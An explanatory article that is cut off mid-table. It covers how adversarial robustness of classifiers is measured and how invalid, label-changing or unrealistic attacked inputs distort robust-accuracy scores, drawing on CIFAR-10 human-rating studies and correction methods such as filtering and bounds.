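# Correcting robustness scores when the test inputs are invalid or unrealistic

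## What does accuracy under attack measure, and what does it assume?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Developers train it on labelled examples and report its accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. This accuracy measures performance on ordinary inputs. In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate image classifier fail. An input that someone has altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still gives the right answer when people tamper with its inputs.

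Evaluators measure robustness by altering test inputs and counting how many the classifier labels correctly. Usually an attack algorithm searches for the most damaging alterations. Other test sets contain images with added blur or noise, or inputs from a generative model. All these tests assume that the altered inputs could occur and still deserve their original labels. If some inputs fail either condition, the resulting percentage reflects both the classifier's faults and faults in the test.

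### From one input to a score

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget limits how far an attack may change these numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, sets the main budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This means an attack may move any colour value by up to 8 steps, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

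Projected gradient descent, a common attack, needs access to the classifier's internals. For each of the 3,072 values, it computes which direction of change would make the correct answer less likely. It then moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has passed its limit, and repeats, often a hundred times or more. The attack succeeds if the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog" within these limits.

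The procedure used on the photograph also works on a row of a table. Suppose a loan applicant is 24, has worked for five years and rents a flat. The developers have rescaled age (18 to 98) and years of employment (0 to 50) to run from 0 to 1. They store housing status in separate columns, which for this applicant hold 1 for "rents" and 0 for "owns". A budget of 0.1 per column then lets the attacker change the applicant's age by up to eight years and employment by up to five years, in either direction.

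Now take ten images, with the classifier's predictions before and after an attack:

| Image | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | dog |
| 3 | cat | dog | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog | cat |
| 6 | dog | dog | cat |
| 7 | bird | bird | bird |
| 8 | bird | bird | frog |
| 9 | frog | frog | bird |
| 10 | frog | bird | bird |

Write *x* for the original input, *x′* for the altered one, *y* for the original label, *f* for the classifier and *N* for the number of inputs. With # for "the number of inputs for which", the usual measures are these:

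| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | #(*f(x)* = *y*) / *N* | 8/10 = 80% |
| Robust accuracy | #(*f(x′)* = *y*) / *N* | 3/10 = 30% |
| Misclassification rate under attack | #(*f(x′)* ≠ *y*) / *N* | 7/10 = 70% |
| Attack success rate, over correctly classified inputs | #(*f(x)* = *y* and *f(x′)* ≠ *y*) / #(*f(x)* = *y*) | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Attack success rate, over all inputs | #(*f(x)* = *y* and *f(x′)* ≠ *y*) / *N* | 5/10 = 50% |

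The attack caused five new errors, a success rate of 62.5% of the correctly classified inputs or 50% of all inputs. An evaluator who counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success would report 70%. All three conventions are in use. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) divides by the correctly classified inputs, so the classifier's original mistakes don't count as attack successes. With this denominator, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the correctly classified inputs when any wrong answer will do, and by all inputs when the attacker wants one particular wrong class.

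Readers can't always tell which convention a reported number follows. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, divide by all samples and report 100% success against a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87%. New errors alone could account for at most 87%, so either the count includes mistakes the network made before the attack, or the sample held only images it had classified correctly. Papers also enforce different constraints before they count a success, such as a cap on the number of queries to the classifier, which is why *Back in Black* (2021) calls directly comparing published success rates a fallacy.

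Robust accuracy is also ambiguous, though less so, because formulas differ in which inputs they cover. If the attack had accidentally changed the wrong answer on image 3 to the right one, Dong and colleagues' formula, which covers all attacked inputs, would give 40%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the eight images that the classifier originally got right, so they would still report 30%.

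Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under *every* change the budget permits. Computing this exactly is intractable in general. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes, so when it fails on an image, a damaging change may still exist. The 30% above is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy in this strict sense.

### What has to be true of the altered inputs

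Every formula in the table except clean accuracy compares the model's prediction on an altered input with the original input's label. This comparison makes sense only if the altered input could occur and the label is still correct for it.

Papers usually keep the budget small so that the true label doesn't change. Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this the proximity assumption and treat it as approximately true for small changes. (Some definitions of an adversarial example use the altered input's own label instead of the one inherited from the original.) *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out another assumption, often unstated, that the attacker can set the classifier's input features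 directly. This is harmless for image files, because any 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255 make a picture. But a malware detector may work from features computed from a program, and an attacker who finds a damaging set of feature values may be unable to write a program that has them.

An altered input is invalid if it cannot occur in the domain or if its original label is no longer correct. An input that cannot occur is infeasible, meaning it breaks a rule of the domain. For example, within the budget of 0.1, an attack can lower the loan applicant's age from 24 to 18 and raise her employment from five years to ten, which would mean she started work at eight. It can also set "rents" to 0.9 and "owns" to 0.1, which matches no real housing status. The lender learns nothing about any applicant from a wrong prediction on such a row, and a simple check on the form would have rejected the row.

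A label-changing input is a possible record or image whose correct label has changed to another class or become unclear. Large budgets produce many such images. Carlini and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 a change of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the RobustBench budget, makes most images unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. Labels can also change outside images, as when an attack edits a malicious program until it does no harm. A detector that then answers "benign" is right, but robust accuracy counts the answer as an error.

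Unlike invalid inputs, unrealistic inputs are possible and correctly labelled, but they are very unlikely to turn up in use. For example, a photograph of a cat overlaid with a pattern of small shifts that makes one network misclassify it still shows a cat and can be saved as a file, but no camera will produce it by chance. How much this matters depends on who supplies the inputs. Spammers have a strong incentive to craft messages that get past a filter, whereas Carlini and colleagues suspect that few people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars. An engineer may still want to use the crafted image to test the worst case, but the resulting error rate is not a forecast of how often the network will fail in use.

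Lorenz and colleagues call AutoAttack, the standard CIFAR-10 test, unrealistically strong. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. They trained a simple detector on the frequency content of the images. One version caught all of AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images but missed 53% of those from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will cause an error. This is evidence about detection more than about realism, because AutoAttack was not set up to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about the detector would presumably try to.

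Some test items are wrong before any attack begins. For example, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that some of the supposedly harmful requests in chatbot safety tests were harmless.

### When the attack misses real errors

Invalid inputs can raise or lower a robustness score. A poor attack can only raise it, because even when all the inputs are possible and correctly labelled, the attack misses some of the classifier's errors.

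Carlini and colleagues offer several checks of whether an attack works. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, and a larger budget should never lower it. An attack with access to the classifier's internals should do at least as well as one without. With no budget limit, the success rate should reach 100%, if necessary by turning the input into a genuine member of another class. This last check deliberately uses inputs whose true label has changed, which is sound for testing the attack, but the same inputs would be useless for judging the classifier.

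A strong attack can also be aimed at the wrong target. A recent example involves a defence that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. Developers usually make a classifier robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the training images and teach the classifier to give the altered versions their original labels. Wang and colleagues found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images defeated every variant of this method they tried, and concluded that requiring the same class for the clean and attacked versions was too strict. They gave each of the ten classes a "dummy" partner. In training, a clean cat image is labelled mostly "cat" and an attacked one mostly "dummy cat", with some weight on the other label. In use, the program converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the final answer must still match the original label. The method doesn't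 imply that the attacked image no longer shows a cat.

Wang and colleagues added dummy classes to a standard form of adversarial training and reported 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, averaged over three runs. The same training without dummy classes gave 82.92% and 46.74%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that AutoAttack uses the wrong criterion for success against networks with dummy classes. A network computes a number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. AutoAttack is designed to push the logit of the true class below the highest of the others. Suppose that for an attacked cat the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 5.0 for "dummy cat" and 1.5 for "dog". This meets AutoAttack's criterion, since 2.0 is less than 5.0, but the program converts "dummy cat" back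 to "cat", so the answer is still correct. To cause a real error, the attack must make the logit of an unrelated class higher than those of both "cat" and "dummy cat". Here "dog" is still 3.5 below the higher of the two.

Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both logits at once, with more weight on the higher one. The weight on the true class is 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*·*d*)), where *d* is the logit of the true class minus that of its dummy and the constant *c* sets how sharply the weight shifts. In the example *d* is −3, so with *c* = 1 about 5% of the weight goes to "cat" and 95% to "dummy cat". In 100 steps, compared with AutoAttack's 4,900, the attack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 32.01%. A longer version, which also tried each wrong class as a target, lowered it to 29.52%. By the identity given earlier, the success rate over correctly classified images rises from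 34% to 67%. (A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for this defence, a drop of about the same size.) Robust accuracy also fell for two other versions of the defence, from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

Three older attacks that Yu and colleagues ran for comparison all left robust accuracy above 60%. Their agreement was weak evidence of robustness, because they had the same aim as AutoAttack and so missed the same failures.

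The new attack had the same 8/255 budget as AutoAttack, so the extra errors do not come from larger changes to the images. Someone would have to check separately whether each altered image still shows its class. The new result does undo the improvement claimed for dummy classes. The network with them scores 29.52% under the new attack, well below the 46.74% that Wang and colleagues had reported under AutoAttack for the same training without them.

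## Do invalid inputs make a classifier look weaker or stronger than it is?

Whether invalid inputs raise or lower a robustness score depends on how the classifier answers on them. Suppose an evaluator attacks *N* test inputs and *m* of the altered versions are invalid. Write λ for the invalid share, *m*/*N*. Valid-only accuracy, *V*, is the share of the valid inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Let *M* be the share of the invalid inputs on which its answer matches the original label. (A match on an invalid input is not a correct answer.) Raw robust accuracy *R*, the figure that evaluators usually publish, is a weighted average of the two:

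*R* = (1 − λ) × *V* + λ × *M*

Subtracting *V* from both sides gives the distortion:

*R* − *V* = λ × (*M* − *V*)

A classifier looks weaker than it is when it matches the original label less often on invalid inputs than on valid ones, and stronger when it matches more often. The difference between *R* and *V* can't exceed the share of inputs that are invalid, so if 3% are invalid, the two differ by at most 3 percentage points.

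### Where the distortion comes from

Some failures shouldn't count, such as answering "deer" when an attack has made a horse look like a deer, or misjudging the loan applicant who supposedly started work at age eight. These failures lower *M*. They are probably common, because an attack looks for any change that alters the classifier's answer, and turning the input into a member of another class can do that.

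Other invalid inputs make a classifier look stronger than it is. A classifier is over-robust if it keeps its original prediction after the correct label has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when an attacker changes 20 pixels. Some classifiers still predict "3", which raw accuracy counts as correct. On many such images, robust classifiers disagreed with human labellers, and the more robust ones disagreed more often. One classifier with mathematically proven robustness matched the human labels on 60% of the images made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. Raw accuracy may therefore most overstate the performance of the classifiers trained to be most robust.

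Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of a robustness score is such undeserved credit, or over-robustness, in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They studied classifiers for graphs, which are sets of items joined by links, such as papers joined by citations. An attack adds or removes links. The researchers generated artificial graphs from known probabilities so they could calculate each item's most likely class before and after an attack. They then measured how many link changes a prediction survived, relative to the item's number of links, once counting all changes and once counting only those that left the most likely class the same. If the averages were 1.0 and 0.7, for example, 30% of the apparent robustness would be over-robustness. For a standard graph network, on data where the items' own features revealed little about their class, the figure was 30.3%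 under a weak attack and 11.4% under a stronger one called Nettack.

The simplest way to correct the score is filtering, which means running the attack without regard to validity and discarding its invalid outputs afterwards. An attack normally returns only one altered version of each input. If the evaluator discards that version, they don't learn whether a valid change to the same original would also have fooled the classifier. A filtered score can therefore miss real errors and come out too high.

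### How two classifiers can swap places

In this invented example, an evaluator tests two models on the same 1,000 altered inputs, of which 300 are invalid:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs labelled correctly, of 700 | 500 | 450 |
| Invalid inputs matching the original label, of 300 | 60 | 150 |
| Raw robust accuracy | 560/1,000 = 56.0% | 600/1,000 = 60.0% |
| Valid-only accuracy | 500/700 = 71.4% | 450/700 = 64.3% |

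Model B has higher raw accuracy than model A, but A is more accurate on valid inputs. Raw accuracy makes both models look weaker than they are, by 15.4 points for A and 4.3 points for B. The gap is smaller for B because it kept the original label on half of the invalid inputs. If B had kept it on 240 of them, its raw accuracy would be 69.0%, and B would look stronger than it is.

Whether the raw scores rank A and B correctly depends on how many inputs are invalid. A leads by 7.1 points on valid inputs, and B leads by 30 points on invalid ones. If those rates stay fixed, the raw scores are equal when 19.2% of the inputs are invalid. Above that share, the raw scores wrongly rank B ahead of A.

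Something similar happens with real test sets, even without an attack. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used the same kind of weighted average to study wrongly labeled photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. An algorithm flagged 5,440 labels as suspicious, and five paid workers reviewed each image. The workers rejected 2,916 of the labels, and for 1,428 of the images a majority agreed on the algorithm's alternative.

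The researchers ranked 34 networks on those 1,428 images alone. NASNet, a large network, came first when scored against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The corrections hardly affected the ranking on the full test set, because the 1,428 images made up only 2.9% of those with a clear label. Once the researchers had raised this share to 9% by removing correctly labelled images at random, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

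The size of NASNet's fall should be treated with some caution because the algorithm used a ResNet-50 to find the suspicious labels and suggest the alternatives, which may have favoured networks that make similar predictions. Still, the full-set result fits the formula, under which a few per cent of bad items seldom change a ranking unless the models are already close.

The effect of invalid inputs also depends on the strength of the attack. On their artificial graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that adjusting the score for changes of class could significantly change the ranking of the classifiers under weak attacks, but did not change it under strong ones.

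Two classifiers are often tested on different altered inputs. AutoAttack, for example, generates a new set for each classifier, so the share of invalid inputs can differ. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that images altered to attack a robust network fool people more easily. A more robust classifier may therefore be tested on more invalid inputs than a less robust one, and filtering them out would leave the two with different test sets.

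Filtering also assumes that the discarded originals are exactly as hard to attack as the rest. Suppose the 300 invalid inputs are table rows that break the domain's rules, and the evaluator attacks the 300 originals again with a constraint-aware attack, which searches only, or preferentially, among rows that obey the rules. If this attack fools model A on 180 of them, A withstands the attack on 500 + 120 = 620 of the 1,000 originals, or 62.0%, well below the filtered 71.4%. The filtered figure would be right if the new attack succeeded on about 86 of the 300, the same 28.6% failure rate that A has on the other 700.

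### When nobody knows which inputs are invalid

An evaluator may have good reason to think that 300 of the 1,000 inputs are invalid without knowing which ones. Valid-only accuracy is then unknown, but it has limits. Suppose the classifier matches the original label on *k* of the *N* inputs, and *j* of those matches fall on invalid inputs. Then

*V* = (*k* − *j*) / (*N* − *m*)

The worst case for the classifier is that all *m* invalid inputs are among its matches, so that *j* = *m*. In the best case none are, and *j* = 0. Therefore

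(*k* − *m*) / (*N* − *m*) ≤ *V* ≤ *k* / (*N* − *m*)

This holds if *m* is at most *k* and at most *N* − *k*. If *m* is larger than *k*, there are too few matches to contain all the invalid inputs, and the lower bound is 0%. If *m* is larger than *N* − *k*, there are too few failures to contain them all, and the upper bound is 100%.

For model A the bounds are 260/700 = 37.1% and 560/700 = 80.0%. For model B they are 42.9% and 85.7%. These ranges overlap too much to show which model is better. The distance between the bounds is *m*/(*N* − *m*), here 42.9 points, regardless of the classifier's score. With only 50 invalid inputs it would be 5.3 points, which is narrow enough to be useful.

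These bounds come from economics. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1992) studied what a researcher can learn from a sample in which some unknown records are wrong. They proved that the bounds are tight, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further information. The researcher needs only an upper limit on the share of wrong records, because the range for a smaller share lies inside the range for a larger one. An evaluator who is sure that at most 300 inputs are invalid can therefore use the same figures.

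Horowitz and Manski also derived a wider pair of bounds, *R* − λ and *R* + λ, which for model A are 26.0% and 86.0%. In a robustness test, these bound the accuracy the classifier would have had if the attack had returned a valid version of every original. The narrower bounds apply to this accuracy only if an output's validity is unrelated to whether the classifier would have correctly classified a valid version of the same original. Filtering relies on the same assumption, which is doubtful because an image that an attack can easily turn into another class may also be harder for the classifier to label correctly.

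A survey example shows how much it can matter to assume that errors are unrelated to the truth. *Skip sequencing* (2008) analyses data from 1990 in which 7.3% of respondents reported needing help with bathing or showering. If up to 25% of the answers could be wrong, the true share lies between 0% and 32.3%. Assuming that errors are unrelated to people's true condition lowers the upper bound to 9.7%. The lower bound is zero in both cases because the possible errors outnumber the reported cases.

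Ranking two classifiers on shared inputs takes less information than measuring the accuracy of either one. If both models match an input's original label, or both miss it, the input affects their valid-only accuracies equally. Only inputs on which exactly one model matches the original label can decide the order. In the example, there may be as few as 140 of these among the 1,000 inputs: 50 valid inputs that only A gets right and 90 invalid inputs on which only B keeps the original label. Checking the validity of those 140 would then be enough to show that A is ahead.

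### Why checking only the failures flatters the score

Checking inputs takes time, so an evaluator may check only those that the classifier got wrong. If the validity judge (the person, rule checker or model that decides whether an altered input is valid) then removes *r* of the *N* − *k* failures, the score changes from *k*/*N* to *k*/(*N* − *r*). No decision by the judge can lower the score, because all the undeserved passes still count.

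A judge who makes no mistakes would remove 240 of model A's failures and report an accuracy of 560/760 = 73.7%, while A's true accuracy on valid inputs is 71.4%. For model B, the judge would remove 150 failures and report 600/850 = 70.6%, while the true figure is 64.3%. Removing only failures overstates B's accuracy more because B has more passes on invalid inputs, and this shrinks the gap between the models from 7.1 points to 3.1. Even a judge who decided whether to remove each failure by tossing a coin would raise A's score from 56.0% to about 71.8%.

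Checking every test input and removing the invalid ones can raise or lower the score. It raises the score only if invalid inputs make up a larger share of the failures than of the passes. For model A, they are 55% of the failures and 11% of the passes, so its score rises.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake when comparing a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. In "discrepant resolution", they use a better test to recheck only the cases where the two tests disagree, then revise the results. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* works through a study of 220 people. The two tests agreed on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The better test showed that the new one was right in eight of the nine disagreements, which raised the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the people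 they agreed on, so the new test was right for 212 people, or 96.4%.

The regulator's guidance advises against revising results this way and notes that replacing the better test with a coin flip would also improve the apparent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise reports that experts typically advise against it because the resulting estimates are biased.

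It is risky to assume that unchecked items are sound. In the ImageNet study, the first round of checks covered only images the algorithm had flagged, and gave an estimate that about 6% of all labels were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts review 1,000 unflagged images. The experts rejected 16% of those labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. In more than half of the newly found problems, the image showed both the labelled class and another one, so the original label was incomplete rather than plainly wrong.

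Bartoldson and colleagues checked only the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their classifier got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, and removing these raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If a tenth of the 7,371 images it got right were also invalid, removing those too would bring the corrected accuracy down to 77.7%. Checking only the errors could therefore account for part of the increase, but it would account for all of it only if about 28% of the images the classifier got right were invalid, the same share as among those it got wrong.

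The remedy in the FDA guidance is to check at least a subset of the cases that agree. For model A, the evaluator could check all 440 failures and a random 100 of the 560 passes. If 11 of those 100 were invalid, the evaluator would estimate that about 62 of the 560 passes were. The 100 extra checks would remove most of the bias, giving a corrected score of (560 − 62) / (1,000 − 240 − 62) = 71.3%, close to the true 71.4%. With sampling error, the 95% range would be about 70% to 73%.

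### What each correction changes in the formula

Evaluators can correct the inputs, the labels or the way they calculate the score. Northcutt and colleagues relabeled an image if the workers agreed on a new label and dropped the image if they didn't. Gosch and colleagues count only changes that preserve the class as attacks, so their search excludes inputs whose label would change. Bartoldson and colleagues filtered their images and compared the classifier with people. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images. If a judge can't decide whether some inputs are valid, the evaluator can report two scores, one that treats them all as valid and one that treats them all as invalid. In its guidance, the FDA suggests a similar pair of figures for unclear test results.

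The table applies each correction to model A. As before, *N* = 1,000, *m* = 300, *k* = 560 and *R* = 56.0%. The number of valid inputs that the model labels correctly is *a* = 500. If a correction needs information that the example lacks, the last column gives an invented value.

| Correction | What the evaluator does | Score after the correction | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Discards the invalid outputs | *a* / (*N* − *m*) | 500/700 = 71.4% |
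| Repair | Changes each invalid output to the nearest input that obeys the rules, then tests the classifier again | (*a* + *r*) / *N*, where *r* is the number of repaired inputs labelled correctly | 70.0% if *r* = 200 |
| Restrict the search | Runs an attack that returns only valid inputs | #(*f(x′)* = *y*) / *N* with every *x′* valid, so λ = 0 | 62.0% if the attack fools the model on 180 of the 300 originals and the other 700 results stay the same |
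| Relabel | Replaces *y* with the new correct label on label-changing inputs | (*a* + *c*) / *N*, where *c* is the number of these inputs on which the classifier gives the new label | At most 74.0% if all 300 have a clear new label, because 60 answers still match the old one |
| Penalise | Keeps the invalid inputs but gives each failure on them a weight *w* below 1 | 1 − (valid failures + *w* × invalid failures) / *N* | 1 − (200 + 120)/1,000 = 68.0% if *w* = 0.5 |
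| Compare with people | Divides by *H*, the share of the same altered inputs to which people give the original label | *R* / *H* | 56/75 = 74.7% if *H* = 75% |
| Give bounds | Estimates how many inputs are invalid without identifying them | From (*k* − *m*) / (*N* − *m*) to *k* / (*N* − *m*) | 37.1% to 80.0% |

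## How often do altered images stop showing their class?

Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images among a network's failures on CIFAR-10 while investigating why robust accuracy had stalled. In 2024 classifiers could label almost every unaltered CIFAR-10 image correctly, but the best robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget was about 71%. The researchers trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic images, fitted formulas to the results and extrapolated. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. Either the formulas were wrong or about a tenth of the attacked images no longer showed the class they were labeled with, so the researchers inspected the images.

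### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 images

Their best network set a record under AutoAttack but failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images. They worked at their own pace in batches of 100, choosing one of the ten classes for each image and marking their confidence as low or high. Afterwards they did the same for the unattacked versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

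The average person gave the original label to about 1,675 of the attacked images, or 64%, and GPT-4 gave it to 1,160, or 44%. People's average accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and everyone's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. One correct answer given with low confidence was not enough, because a rater who recognises nothing in the image still has a one in ten chance of guessing the right class. If all four guess at random with low confidence, at least one will be right 34% of the time, but two or more will be right only 5% of the time, so few unreadable images pass by luck. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 passed and 727 failed.

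Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images, about 284, deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In one attacked photograph of a horse, people saw a dog, although the attack changed no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The other 443 or so are ambiguous and show no clear object.

The correction removes all 727 from the test:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 |
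|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371/10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371/9,273 = 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's on its failures | 9,046/10,000 = 90.46% | 8,945/9,273 = 96.46% |

The lower row estimates how well a person would do on the whole test. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, and adds the average person's correct answers on the rest.

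An evaluator could also relabel the deceptive images instead of discarding them. By definition, the network's answer on each of these images is the class that most people saw, so all 284 answers would count as correct. With the ambiguous images still removed, the score would be 7,655/9,557, or 80.1%. For this network, filtering and relabelling give nearly the same score.

Removing the invalid images barely changes the gap between the network and people on the same images. People lead by 16.8 points before the correction and 17.0 points after it, while the network's score rises from 81.5% to 82.4% of the human score. The raw score of 73.71% is misleading mainly to readers who assume that a person would score 100%. The comparison favours people, because AutoAttack chose its changes to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their human figures don't show how well people would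 do against attacks aimed at them.

### How firm is 79.49%?

The raters never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right. If 200 of those were also invalid, the figure would change only slightly, to 7,171/9,073, or 79.04%. The human estimate is more sensitive to the missing ratings, because it is calculated as if people would get all 7,371 images right. If the average person misread 3% of them, the estimate would fall from 90.46% to 88.2%.

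There were also only three raters, all from the team whose network was being tested. They knew CIFAR-10 well, and they knew from the rating web page that the images were perturbed. Every 100 images they wrongly accepted or rejected would change the corrected score by about 0.9 points.

The count of 727 removed images may be too high or too low. In a trial on some of the images, a prompt that mentioned the attack raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 5%, but the researchers kept the simpler prompt. A more accurate fourth rater would have lifted more images over the two-vote threshold, so fewer would have been removed. On the other hand, one confident person could make an image valid even if the other three raters disagreed, so a majority rule would have removed more images.

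Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise even before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack counts these among the failures. The people also got some originals wrong, and their average accuracy on the clean versions works out at between 85% and 89%, depending on whether "25% lower" means a proportion or percentage points. Applying the same validity rule to their answers on the clean versions would separate the images that the attack spoiled from those that were already unclear.

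Comparing networks raises a bigger difficulty, because an attack on one network may make a photograph unreadable while an attack on another leaves it clear. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. The previous record holder scored 70.69%. If it had withstood the attack on 100 of the 727 originals, removing all 727 would leave it with 6,969 correct answers out of 9,273, or 75.2%, and the newer network's lead would grow from 3.0 points to 4.3. Much of that increase would occur because the list was drawn from the newer network's failures. A fair comparison requires judging the images made for each network separately.

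Bartoldson and colleagues take some support from the agreement between their human estimate of 90.46% and the ceiling in their formulas, but the agreement is looser than it looks because the ceiling differs between formulas. They convert a network's predicted loss, a measure of its error, into accuracy with the line 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. One of their formulas has a minimum loss of 0.48, which gives a ceiling of 89.8%. Another, fitted to more of their training runs, has a minimum of 0.52, which gives 86.8%. Both formulas imply that the network will always misclassify some attacked images, but neither can show how many of those images are invalid.

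If the raters' judgements were right, at least 7.3% of the whole test set had become invalid for this one network.

### Why the attacked network matters

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested researchers' long-held assumption that changes this small could not affect people. The study recruited 119 people online and used photographs from nine classes of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and then pressed one of nine buttons. The researchers had altered the images using projected gradient descent against four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different budgets.

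Their perturbation budget limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 150,528 values. With values running from 0 to 1, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise a photograph after random noise of size 30. The researchers therefore treated 30 as the largest change at which people were still supposed to see the image correctly. Spread evenly, a change of 30 is about 20 steps out of 255 per colour value, roughly two and a half times the CIFAR-10 budget.

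Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers, even at that size. But when the attacks targeted a network with moderate adversarial training, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class.

The 90% figure alone doesn't show whether an altered image of a frog came to look like a bird or just became unreadable, because the experiment had no button for "none of these". If an attack had made every image unreadable, people guessing among the nine buttons would have missed the original class 89% of the time.

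In a companion experiment, the researchers attacked a robust network to make each image look like one particular other class. People chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance, so many of the images did show something new. When the researchers instead blended the original with a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, people chose the target no more often than for unaltered images. The attack was therefore far more efficient than blending at changing what people saw.

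The effect also didn't depend on the particular photographs. The success rate was 51% for images of the same animals from another source and 55% for assorted pictures from the internet and social media. In the experiment with no target class, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. People still needed about twice as large a change as the network for the same effect.

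This is probably because an ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attack can change its answer by altering them. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to these patterns. An attack within the same budget then has to alter the edges, textures and colours that people also use to recognise the object. Bartoldson and colleagues saw such alterations in the successful attacks on their network.

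Subtracting the same percentage of invalid inputs from every network's results overcorrects the scores of networks without adversarial training, whose failures are mostly genuine, and undercorrects the scores of the most robust networks.

However, Gaziv and colleagues' results cannot provide the percentage for CIFAR-10, because their images had 49 times as many pixels, their largest changes were bigger, and their viewers saw each image only briefly. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters could look for as long as they liked and still failed to recognize the original class in many images, which is better evidence that those images no longer showed it.

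The same problem can occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues altered a photograph of a horse using the weaker attack that they used to make training examples. The result was something between a horse and a dog, but training would still have rewarded the network for answering "horse".

### Images from test generators

Software engineers often use test input generators to look for a classifier's weaknesses. These programs alter an image with a known label until the classifier gives a different answer. Some have no firm limit on the total change, and all rely on the assumption that the original label still applies.

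Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 online assessors check images from five generators. Each generator had to produce 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s (the MNIST dataset), 100 from 5s in photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 20 from photographs of pizza (ImageNet). Two assessors looked at each image. For the digits, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the image showed none. For the ImageNet images, they chose between pizza, the class that the classifier had predicted, some other object and no real object.

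Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can confidently assign it *any* class in the dataset, and they measure separately whether it keeps its original label. A 5 that has turned into a clear 6 is valid by their definition, but it can't count as a failure of the classifier. What an evaluator needs is the share of images that pass both tests. Multiplying the two percentages for each generator gives approximately this:

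| Generator | How it alters an image | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes the lighting or adds patches | 75% | 61% | 85% |
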